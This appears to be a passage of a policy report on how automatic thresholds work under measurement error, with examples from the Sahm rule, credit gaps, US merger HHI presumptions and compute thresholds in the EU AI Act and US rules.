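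Revisions also make it hard to judge afterwards whether officials followed a rule. *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides 1997; journal version 2001) compared the formula's rates for 1987 to 1992 on original and revised data and found differences of up to almost two percentage points. On revised data, the Federal Reserve's rate in 1992 looks lower than the rule required, and some observers explained this as help for an economy short of credit. On the data available in 1992, the rate was higher than the rule required, so the Federal Reserve was not being lenient by that measure. Anyone who reviews decisions under a comply-or-explain duty should therefore use the figures officials had at the time, and those figures need to be kept for this purpose.

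### Why the most recent estimate is the least reliable

Orphanides and van Norden (2002) found in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* that better data would solve only a small part of the problem. They tested several ways of separating the trend in US output from its ups and downs. Revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself, and most came from changes in the estimated trend. A rapid rise in output may be a temporary boom or the start of lasting faster growth, and an estimate for the current quarter lacks the later data that would show which. *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later check on the central bank's own estimates, finds that they no longer exaggerate slack as they did in the 1980s, but that revisions are still as large as the gap.

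The credit-to-GDP gap has the same weakness. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the US gap in three ways: from data as first published, from revised data up to the quarter in question, and from revised data for the whole period up to 2010. The first two results were similar, so revisions to the data mattered little. Both differed greatly from the third because later years changed the trend.

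With the smoothing that the Basel formula uses, the gap calculated at the time had the wrong sign in 27% of quarters. Edge and Meisenzahl also tested an alarm that sounds when the gap is in the top tenth of its historical range. The alarm sounded in 91% of the quarters that later data placed in the top tenth, but most of its alarms were false, since later data confirmed only 40% of them.

Two of these fell in late 2001, at the end of a recession, and in mid-2003. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated what would have happened if regulators had responded to the first by requiring two more points of capital. Banks would have been $24.4 billion short of the new requirement. Earlier research suggested that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by between $1.86 and $3.16, depending on whether banks fall short of their own target or of a legal requirement. The low estimate is therefore 24.4 × 1.86,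 or about $45 billion. For the high estimate, they used the larger multiplier and assumed that banks would also want a safety margin, for which they would need another $34.4 billion:

24.4 × 3.16 + 34.4 × 1.86 ≈ $141 billion

In that case inflation-adjusted bank lending, which was flat over the following year, would have shrunk about as much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. For 2003 the range is $53 billion to $162 billion. Edge and Meisenzahl did not estimate the benefits of the extra capital. They doubt that discretion would always have prevented the mistake, because officials who believed the signal might have raised the requirement even in a recession.

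### Whether the credit gap still predicts crises

Defenders of the credit gap reply that Edge and Meisenzahl were wrong to call an alarm false whenever later data lowered the gap, because a bank supervisor wants to know whether a crisis will follow. A US banking crisis began in 2007, so the 2003 alarm might count as a very early warning. In data for 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, the gap calculated without later data predicted banking crises two to five years ahead better than five other single indicators, including credit growth and property prices.

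Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, accept much of the criticism but think the indicator can be repaired. They found that revisions across 26 countries were about as large as the gap itself. But the errors last for years, so past errors help predict the current one. Their method estimates past errors, uses them to forecast today's error, and subtracts that forecast from the current gap.

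They then scored each version on how well it separated the year before a crisis from other times. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary gap scored 0.73, the corrected gap 0.77 and the gap calculated with hindsight 0.86. The hindsight score is inflated because the collapse of credit after a crisis pulls the later trend down and makes the boom before it stand out. The correction helped less in predicting crises two years ahead, which is when an authority would need to start raising capital requirements.

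*Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps for macroprudential policy* (Boum Galiana and Bouvatier, 2025) proposes using forecasts of credit and GDP to calculate the gap. It finds that this helps detect the early stages of a credit boom, although forecast quality varies by country. Both proposals make the indicator depend on a forecasting model, and a bank could dispute that model if the indicator automatically raised its capital requirement.

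The defence is convincing for an indicator that informs officials but weaker for an automatic trigger, because even the best available indicator can give too many false alarms to justify a costly response.

### The Sahm rule and the recession that did not come

Unemployment is much easier to measure than potential output or a credit trend. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm used it to design a trigger for government payments to households early in a recession, before legislators could agree on a rescue. The payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.

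The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that unemployment met the rule's condition by the fourth month of all nine US recessions since 1960. Unemployment also met the condition too early in 1959 and 1969, and in November 1976, when there was no recession. A signal by the fourth month is fast, because the committee of economists that officially dates US recessions sometimes announces one only after it has ended.

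In July 2024 unemployment met the Sahm rule's condition again. The rates for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%, or 0.53 points above the earlier low of 3.6%. No recession followed. On the day the July figures came out, Sahm had said she was not worried that one was already under way (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

The problem was with the rule, not the unemployment figures. Unemployment rises when firms cut jobs, but also when more people start looking for work, and Sahm explained that her rule cannot tell these apart. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a similar point, citing immigration (Fortune, 2024). But according to the Congressional Research Service, people entering or re-entering the workforce accounted for only about one-third of the past year's increase in unemployment, and people who had lost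 their jobs for almost two-thirds. Even so, employment was still growing, and the economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter.

Congress never adopted Sahm's payments, so the false alarm cost the government nothing. Under her 2019 proposal, the government would have sent households 0.7% of GDP in the first year, or roughly $200 billion in 2024. The economy was still growing at the time, and inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target.

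A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for that month. The Sahm rule uses a three-month average of that rate, so it had no input for October, November or December.

Anyone applying the rule in November had to choose a substitute for the October rate. The rate was first published as 4.4% for September and 4.6% for November, and the lowest earlier average was 4.07%. Only an October rate of 4.7% or more would have triggered the rule, so every plausible substitute gave the same result. In a closer case, whoever chose the substitute would have decided whether the government paid out billions of dollars. A law with an automatic trigger should specify a substitute in advance, or specify who chooses it.

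### When those bound by a figure control it

The errors described so far were honest, but a government bound by a threshold may also have a reason to misreport, as Greece did. To qualify for the euro, EU countries had to keep their deficits at or below 3% of GDP. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reviewed Greece's accounts and raised the reported deficit for 1999, the year that counted for its entry, from 1.8% to 3.4%. By then Greece had been using the euro for years, and nobody proposed to expel it.

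In spring 2009 the Greek government reported that it expected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. In October a newly elected government raised the figure to 12.5%, and by November 2010 Eurostat put it at 15.4%. The false first figure was already above the EU limit, but it hid the size of the deficit, which was five times the limit. A response ladder would need that information. In January 2010 the European Commission blamed weak methods and political pressure on the statisticians, and the EU then gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national accounts.

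Greek prosecutors later charged Andreas Georgiou, who had led the reformed statistical office since 2010, with inflating the deficit, although Eurostat had accepted his figures. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. Other statisticians may conclude from his case that correcting a false figure is riskier than leaving it alone.

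The United States' strong tradition of independent statistics did not protect the head of its labour statistics agency from dismissal. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are routine because many employers answer the survey late, but this one was unusually large. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures had been rigged. The bureau continued to publish bad news, estimating in September that employment in March had been 911,000 lower than it had previously reported.

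A president dismissed an official over the jobs figures even though no law tied a response to them. The pressure on statisticians would probably be greater if crossing a threshold automatically led to large payments or new restrictions. The body that measures an indicator therefore needs protection from those the response would affect and from the government that carries it out. It also needs protection when it revises a figure, because it may stop making revisions if it fears punishment for them.

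### Ways to reduce false alarms

Averaging is the simplest remedy. Suppose that unemployment has been steady at 4.0% and a survey error raises it to 4.6% for one month. That figure would trigger a rule that responds to a rise of 0.5 points in a single month's data, but the three-month average would reach only 4.2%. If the rise is real and lasts, the average goes to 4.2%, 4.4% and then 4.6%, so the response starts two months late. Averaging also removes only errors that cancel out. In the 1970s, estimates of the output gap were wrong in the same direction year after year, so an average over several years would have been wrong too.

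A rule can also require several indicators to cross their thresholds before it triggers. If two indicators each detect 80% of dangers and give a false alarm in 20% of safe periods, and their errors are unrelated, requiring both reduces false alarms to 4% of safe periods but also reduces detection to 64% of dangers. Requiring employment to be falling as well would have prevented the Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024, but it would also have tied the trigger to the jobs figures that the bureau revised heavily a year later.

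Using several indicators offers little protection against error if they share an assumption. Between 1964 and 1974, researchers estimated potential output with different methods but got similar results, and almost all of them missed the slowdown.

Legislators can also set two thresholds with a wide zone between them. Nothing happens below the lower one, officials use their judgment between the two, and the response is automatic above the upper one. Edge and Meisenzahl's figures help show how wide the zone should be. With the Basel smoothing, later data lowered the US credit gap by an average of 2.6 points, and the revisions had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If revisions follow a bell curve and do not depend on the size of the gap, a first reading of 2 points has about a 70% chance of ending up below 2, and a first reading of 10 points has about a 13% chance of doing so. The Basel buffer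 rises between gaps of 2 and 10 points, so an automatic response would be much easier to defend at 10. The drawback is that a real boom may spend years in the middle zone, where officials are free to do nothing.

A response can also start when the indicator reaches the upper threshold and end only when the indicator falls below the lower one. This stops small revisions from turning the response on and off, but it keeps a mistaken response in place for longer.

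Finally, governments can choose responses that they can undo. Banks have a year to meet a higher buffer, which gives the authority time to check the alarm again. In Edge and Meisenzahl's data, 38% of alarms had disappeared after a year, so the authority could have cancelled those increases before they took effect. But 60% disappeared eventually, and banks would already have cut their lending in response to the ones that took longer than a year. Payments to households are harder to undo because people will have spent the money. A licence requirement for AI chips would be easy to lift if better estimates of computing power showed that it was unnecessary, but companies that expected it to be lifted might delay their purchases instead of changing their plans.

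## Concentration thresholds in merger review: a number that shifts the burden of proof

US merger law deals with unreliable indicators by letting the merging companies dispute them in court. If a merger would push concentration in a market past a threshold, judges presume it is illegal, but the companies can present evidence that the figure is misleading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice enforce the law and publish the thresholds in joint guidelines, which they have revised several times.

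### How the index works

The agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. They write shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 together.

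When two firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the sum. The index therefore rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

This assumes that the merged firm keeps all the customers of both.

Suppose six firms have shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,850. If the two smallest merge, it rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 2,050. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 guidelines, sets thresholds of 1,800 for the index after a merger and 100 for the rise. This merger exceeds both, so the agencies would presume it illegal. They would not have done so under the 2010 guidelines, which set the thresholds at 2,500 and 200.

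The lower thresholds catch many more mergers. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) points out, the agencies now presume harm when a merger reduces seven firms of roughly equal size to six. Seven equal firms score 1,429, and a merger of two adds 408, for a total of 1,837. Under the 2010 thresholds, the presumption among equal firms began with a merger from five firms to four.

Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies also presume harm if the merged firm's share exceeds 30% and the index rises by more than 100. A firm with 29% that buys a rival with 2% meets both conditions, even if all the other firms are tiny, because the merged firm has 31% and the index rises by 2 × 29 × 2 = 116.

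### How the thresholds have moved

The statute behind these figures, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, contains no number. It bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In the 1960s the Supreme Court read this so strictly that in *Von's* it ruled against a merger that left the index below 300. According to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, Justice Potter Stewart complained that the only consistency in such decisions was that "the Government always wins". The Attorney General had promised in 1965 to clarify which mergers the Justice Department would challenge, and the department issued its first guidelines in 1968.

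| Guidelines | Highly concentrated market | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Limits based on market shares, not the HHI | – |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 | 100 |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 | 200 |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 | 100 |

Congress did not have to approve any of these changes. When the agencies restored the 1982 figures in 2023, they said those figures better reflected the law and the risk to competition.

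Agency leaders appointed by President Biden issued the 2023 guidelines, and many people expected the Trump administration to withdraw them. The FTC's new chairman kept them in force in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025). He argued that businesses could not plan around guidelines that changed with every administration, and that courts would not rely on them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The FTC Shouldn’t Turn Back the Clock on Merger Analysis* accepts that certainty has value but questions whether these guidelines are worth preserving. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated in July, reports that the guidelines still shape merger review, and the agencies do not appear to have replaced them since.

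### What crossing the threshold changes in court

Crossing the threshold does not stop a merger. Companies must generally notify the agencies of deals worth more than $133.9 million and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies don't ask for more information or sue within that time, the companies may complete the deal, however high the index is. To block the deal, an agency has to go to court, where the presumption begins to matter.

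The presumption comes from *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a Supreme Court case about two merging banks that together controlled at least 30% of their local market. The Court wanted to spare judges elaborate proof of each merger's effect on competition. It held that when a merger gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly raises concentration, judges must block it unless evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to do harm is presented.

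In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Court accepted such evidence. The case concerned two coal producers, one of which had committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts. Its past sales gave it a substantial market share, but it had little coal left to offer new customers.

*Baker Hughes*, a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the procedure that judges now follow:

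1. The government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a properly defined market. Figures on market share can be enough.
2. The companies present evidence that these figures give a false picture of the merger's likely effects. The further the figures are above the thresholds, the stronger this evidence must be.
3. If the companies succeed, the government must present further evidence of harm.

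The government bears the final burden of persuading the judge, as the agencies acknowledge in a submission published as the OECD's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024). The companies therefore only have to cast enough doubt on the figures to make the government prove its case in another way, without having to prove that their merger is harmless. A rule that imposed licensing of AI chips unless the companies proved that their share posed no danger would be stronger. Legislators who wanted such a rule would have to say that the companies bear the burden of persuasion.

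The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges often cite them. In 2024 the FTC challenged a merger of two handbag makers, Tapestry and Capri, which together would have had about 59% of their market. The merger would have raised the index by 1,499 points to 3,646. The judge found the 2023 thresholds "persuasive", called the 2010 ones "an outlier" and blocked the deal.

That merger would have exceeded the 2010 thresholds as well. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, reviewed the written opinions up to October 2025 and found the same in every case brought by the agencies where the judge cited the 2023 guidelines. Both are lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that advises merging companies, but the index values in the opinions support their finding. No judge had yet needed to decide whether a merger that crosses only the lower thresholds,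 like the one in the six-firm example, is presumptively illegal.

An agency can also win without the presumption. In January 2026 a judge blocked Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices, from buying the start-up JenaValve. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the judge was not convinced that the FTC could use the "short cut" of market shares, but accepted its evidence that the two companies were competing closely. The Network Law Review explains that the 30% presumption was unavailable because the merger combined products still in development. Acquisitions of AI developers could pose the same difficulty, since an unreleased system has no market share.

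### How the definition of the market decides the figure

Before calculating market shares, a court has to decide which products and suppliers belong to the market. Courts often use the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one company controls every product in the proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to alternatives, the proposed market is too narrow and must include those alternatives. The test is less precise than it sounds because the two sides usually disagree about how many customers would switch.

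The FTC tried to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings that reduce friction on medical devices. GTCR already owned most of a competitor, Biocoat, and the FTC calculated that the deal would give GTCR more than 50% of the market for outsourced coatings. On 10 November 2025 a judge refused to block the $627 million deal.

According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the judge changed the calculation in three ways. He included the coatings that device makers produce for themselves, which lowered the companies' shares. He also rejected the FTC's use of 2024 revenue, because much of it came from 15-year contracts that renew automatically and so reflected competition from long before. He looked instead at contracts for newly approved devices, of which the two companies had won less than 30%. Third, he took into account their promise to sell part of Biocoat's business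 to another manufacturer, Integer. With these changes the merger no longer exceeded the thresholds, and the judge found no other convincing evidence of harm.

An example with invented shares shows why market size matters so much. Suppose two suppliers with 30% and 22% of outsourced sales merge. Their combined share is 52%, and the index rises by 2 × 30 × 22 = 1,320. If device makers also produce an amount equal to all outsourced sales for their own use, and the judge counts it, the suppliers' shares fall to 15% and 11%. Their combined share is then 26%, and the index rises by only 330. Doubling the market halves each share but divides the rise by four, because the formula multiplies the two shares together. An HHI of AI computing power would depend just as heavily on whether it covered every chip in the world or only those that outside customers can rent.

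The American Economic Liberties Project's *Judge’s GTCR–Surmodics Ruling Highlights Long-Simmering Fault in Merger Review Process* (2025) calls the decision wrong and objects that the companies offered to sell part of Biocoat only after the FTC had sued. Companies that can change a deal during the case can aim for a version just below the threshold. The public cannot easily assess the ruling because the judge gave it orally and, according to Alston & Bird (2025), will not publish a written opinion.

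Much of the discretion in merger review lies in defining the market. It is harder to see than an open decision to ignore a threshold, because everyone appears to be applying the same rule. But the agency proposes one definition, the merging companies propose another, and a judge who works for neither side decides after hearing witnesses. By contrast, a regulator that both defined the AI market and enforced the limit could choose whichever definition gave the result it wanted.

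### Where the threshold should lie

The current test combines the level of the index with how much the merger raises it. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, found theoretical and empirical grounds for ignoring the level when the concern is that the merged firm will raise prices on its own. They also argued that the 2010 thresholds, then in force, might let through many mergers that harm consumers.

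A standard model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce, helps explain why the level may not matter. In the model, each firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, is

margin = market share / ε

where ε is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. With ε = 2, a firm with 10% of the market has a margin of 5%, so its cost per unit is 95% of the price. If two such firms merge, the merged firm has 20% of the market and will want a margin of 10%. It will leave the price unchanged only if its costs fall to 90% of the price, a saving of about 5%. The calculation uses the shares of the two merging firms and nothing about the others, so the required saving is the same whether they have four large rivals or forty small ones.

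*The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines* (Wohlleben and Bernardini, 2025) tested the thresholds on simulated mergers. Wohlleben and Bernardini work at Bates White and AlixPartners, consultancies whose economists give evidence in merger cases. They generated 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each, picked two firms at random to merge, and calculated the effect on prices, assuming that each merger cut costs by 0% to 5%. They counted a merger as beneficial if the average price fell and as harmful if it rose by at least 2%.

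| Test | Beneficial mergers flagged | Harmful mergers missed | All mergers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 thresholds | 14.5% | 2.7% | 38.5% |
| 2023 thresholds | 53.1% | 0.03% | 77.7% |
| Rise above 200, any level | 32.8% | 0% | 58.2% |

The 2023 thresholds miss almost no harmful mergers but flag more than half of the beneficial ones. A test based only on the rise in concentration makes fewer errors of both kinds. When Wohlleben and Bernardini repeated the exercise with firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, the 2023 thresholds flagged 29.6% of beneficial mergers and missed 1.1% of harmful ones, compared with 8.1% and 0.9% for the test based on the rise.

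These rates depend on the assumed cost savings. In models of this kind, a merger without savings raises prices, so assuming larger savings would have made more of the mergers beneficial. The ranking of the tests is more reliable than the rates, because Wohlleben and Bernardini obtained the same ranking under several different assumptions about how firms compete.

Studies of real mergers give the thresholds more support. The agencies cite Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, who examined 50 mergers among makers of packaged consumer goods. Prices rose by 1.5% on average, and they rose more where concentration had increased more. John Kwoka compared price changes after 40 mergers with the HHI thresholds and found that the thresholds correctly predicted the outcome in the vast majority. Such studies can't include the mergers that the agencies blocked, which would probably have been more harmful.

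The best argument for keeping the level of concentration in the test is that a few large firms may find it easier to avoid competing with one another. In 2008 the brewers SABMiller and Molson Coors combined their US operations. The Justice Department had focused on what the combined company, MillerCoors, would do on its own, and expected cost savings to make it a stronger rival to Anheuser-Busch. Miller and Weinberg later found that prices rose by 6% to 8% at both MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch, which suggests that the two had begun to compete less hard.

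Wohlleben and Bernardini doubt that the HHI detects this danger well. In their model, firms can keep prices high together only if each of them gains more by cooperating than by undercutting the others. This is easier for firms of similar size, but the HHI is higher when firms differ in size. Most of their simulated mergers made cooperation harder, and those that made it easier tended to be between small firms. They acknowledge that economists disagree about how firms coordinate without an agreement. The beer merger is a real case in which a competitor's prices rose too.

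Some of the disagreement comes from the agencies using the same thresholds for two purposes: to choose which mergers to investigate and to argue in court that a merger is illegal. A false alarm does much less harm in an investigation than in a court case that may end the deal, so a lower threshold makes sense for investigations. The 2010 guidelines came closer to this. As Paul Weiss explains, a merger that raised the index by more than 100 points, to between 1,500 and 2,500, often warranted scrutiny, but the presumption applied only above 2,500. The merger in the six-firm example would have fallen into the range for scrutiny. The 2023 guidelines have only the presumption.

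### Which mergers the agencies challenge

According to Ferguson's memo, companies usually notify the agencies of 35 to 50 deals a week, or roughly 1,800 to 2,600 a year. The agencies challenge only a small number of them. Many of the others involve companies that do not compete with each other, but the agencies also do not challenge some mergers above their own thresholds. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the agencies challenge a merger when they expect it to raise prices by more than about 4% to 8%. In Wohlleben and Bernardini's simulation, mergers that cross the 2023 thresholds but not the 2010 ones raised prices by only 1% to 2% on average. If both estimates are roughly right, the agencies will seldom challenge mergers that cross only the new thresholds.

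Carl Shapiro, an economist who helped write the 2010 guidelines, foresaw this. He told ION Analytics that lowering the thresholds without changing enforcement would "create a bigger gap again between the guidelines and reality", and that the agencies would need far more resources to enforce them. The agencies completed eight significant merger investigations in the first three quarters of 2023, down from an average of 19 in the same months of 2011 to 2022, according to figures published by JD Supra. During the consultation on the guidelines, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, suggested that the agencies announce that they intended to challenge every merger above the thresholds, but they did not.

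The thresholds can still affect deals that never reach a judge. In 2023 the cement maker CalPortland gave up a purchase that would have left Southern California with four suppliers instead of five. The FTC had concluded during its investigation that the deal was presumptively illegal, but had not yet sued. Nobody knows how many companies drop a merger before proposing it because their lawyers have calculated the index. Counting only court cases therefore understates the effect of the thresholds. But companies will take the thresholds less seriously if they see similar deals go through.

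The decision to sue is also open to political influence. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. A senior Justice Department official has defended the role of political appointees in antitrust cases and said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

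But state attorneys general, customers and competitors can also ask a federal court to stop a merger, so the federal government's decision to hold back is less decisive. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes how state attorneys general challenged Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and Nexstar's purchase of Tegna while federal enforcers settled a number of cases. An AI law could likewise let someone other than the regulator go to court when an indicator crosses its threshold.

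### What the presumption gains

The main benefit of the presumption is that it lets an agency act on a prediction. It would be very hard for the agency to prove how much prices will rise after a merger that has not happened, and the companies have most of the relevant information, including their costs, their customers and the contracts they have lost to each other. The presumption gives them a reason to produce it, because a judge who hears nothing to contradict the market shares will rule against them.

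The companies get a hearing before their merger can be blocked, and they can win, as they did in *General Dynamics* and GTCR. The hearing matters most when an indicator has risen for a harmless reason, such as the fire at a rival's data centre in the imaginary 70% law, because the companies can explain the rise. But hearings are slow and expensive, and large companies can afford better experts than small ones. A preliminary ruling can also decide the matter in practice. Tapestry and Capri abandoned their merger soon after a judge temporarily blocked it, without waiting for a full trial.

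Another advantage of merger review is that, like the ban on building in the flood plain, it applies before anyone depends on the result. The FTC's case against Meta shows how much harder it is to act later. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC later sued, arguing that the purchases had helped Meta maintain a monopoly. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly, and the FTC has appealed.

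But Section 7 covers only acquisitions of other companies or their assets, and much of the concentration in AI computing power comes from companies buying new chips and building their own data centres. Chambers lists purchases of new goods in the ordinary course of business among the deals exempt from notification. A company could therefore reach a dominant share of the world's AI chips without triggering the presumption. Some AI laws avoid this gap by basing a presumption on the computing power used to train a model, however the developer obtained it.

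## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known presumption based on the computing power used in training. A company that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model takes on extra safety duties unless it can show that the model poses no large-scale risk. The United States adopted two computing-power thresholds and abandoned both in 2025.

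### Why legislators count operations

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for decimals. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, over and over as it processes data. For most language models, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

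where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, they perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The two methods rely on different records, so each can be used to check the other.

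*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using this measure. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The cost of training rises with the number of operations, so a high threshold spares small developers. Outsiders such as the owner of a data centre can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Finally, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

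Counting operations avoids the arguments over market definition that decide many merger cases, but officials still have to define which operations to include. In its published answers to developers, the European Commission includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. It treats all versions that a company derives from one large training run as a single model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A company could therefore add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ and probably avoid the duties, although the added operations alone are close to the threshold.

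### How the EU presumption works

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, a model comes under the stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

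*Article 52*, in the Commission's text, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer does not prove it. This burden is heavier than in US merger law, where companies only have to cast enough doubt on the government's figures. The Commission itself rules on the argument, though the developer can challenge its decision in the EU courts.

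Delay does not help the developer, because the duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end only if the Commission accepts the developer's argument for exemption. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because according to the Commission's answers, a dangerous model with good protections still counts as a model with systemic risk.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply automatically unless the developer wins its argument, but the Commission has discretion over penalties. It may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or order it to withdraw a model.

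The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes a change necessary, but the Commission decides when that is the case. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

### The first sixteen months

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says its AI Office spent that year discussing compliance with developers, and most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties. The Commission still prefers such discussions, but may use its formal powers where discussion is not enough.

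When enforcement of the EU AI Act began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies.

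Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the rules cover. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same training run count as the same model, so a product launched today under a new name may also have until then. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so, or to have disclosed whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer won an exemption for its model or never notified the Commission.

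The European Commission has not changed the 10²⁵ figure. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the figure as the threshold that the Act "initially" sets and notes that the set of covered models may change. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports. The amendments did not change the threshold.

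The Commission also uses a lower threshold of training computation to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. This threshold was easier to change because it appears only in guidance. After a consultation, the Commission raised it tenfold, from 10²² in its 2025 draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version published that July, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

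### Two American thresholds that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the later EU figure. They had to report their training plans and safety test results, and describe how they protected the models from theft. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was only 10²³. The EA Crux Project's online reference page *Compute Thresholds* explains that this threshold was lower because a much smaller model might help someone make a weapon.

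President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2025 California adopted the same threshold in a state law on advanced AI, which places stricter duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The second American threshold limited computing power itself, which makes it the nearest precedent for a cap on concentration. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could buy practically none. Most other countries would each have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small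 orders and approved companies.

The rule also set percentage limits. A large US cloud company could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the eighteen allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. Such limits do not go out of date as chips improve, because the amount of computing power they allow grows with the company's total.

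Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had opposed the rule from the start. That same week the administration was reportedly close to a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times what the cap would have allowed over three years.

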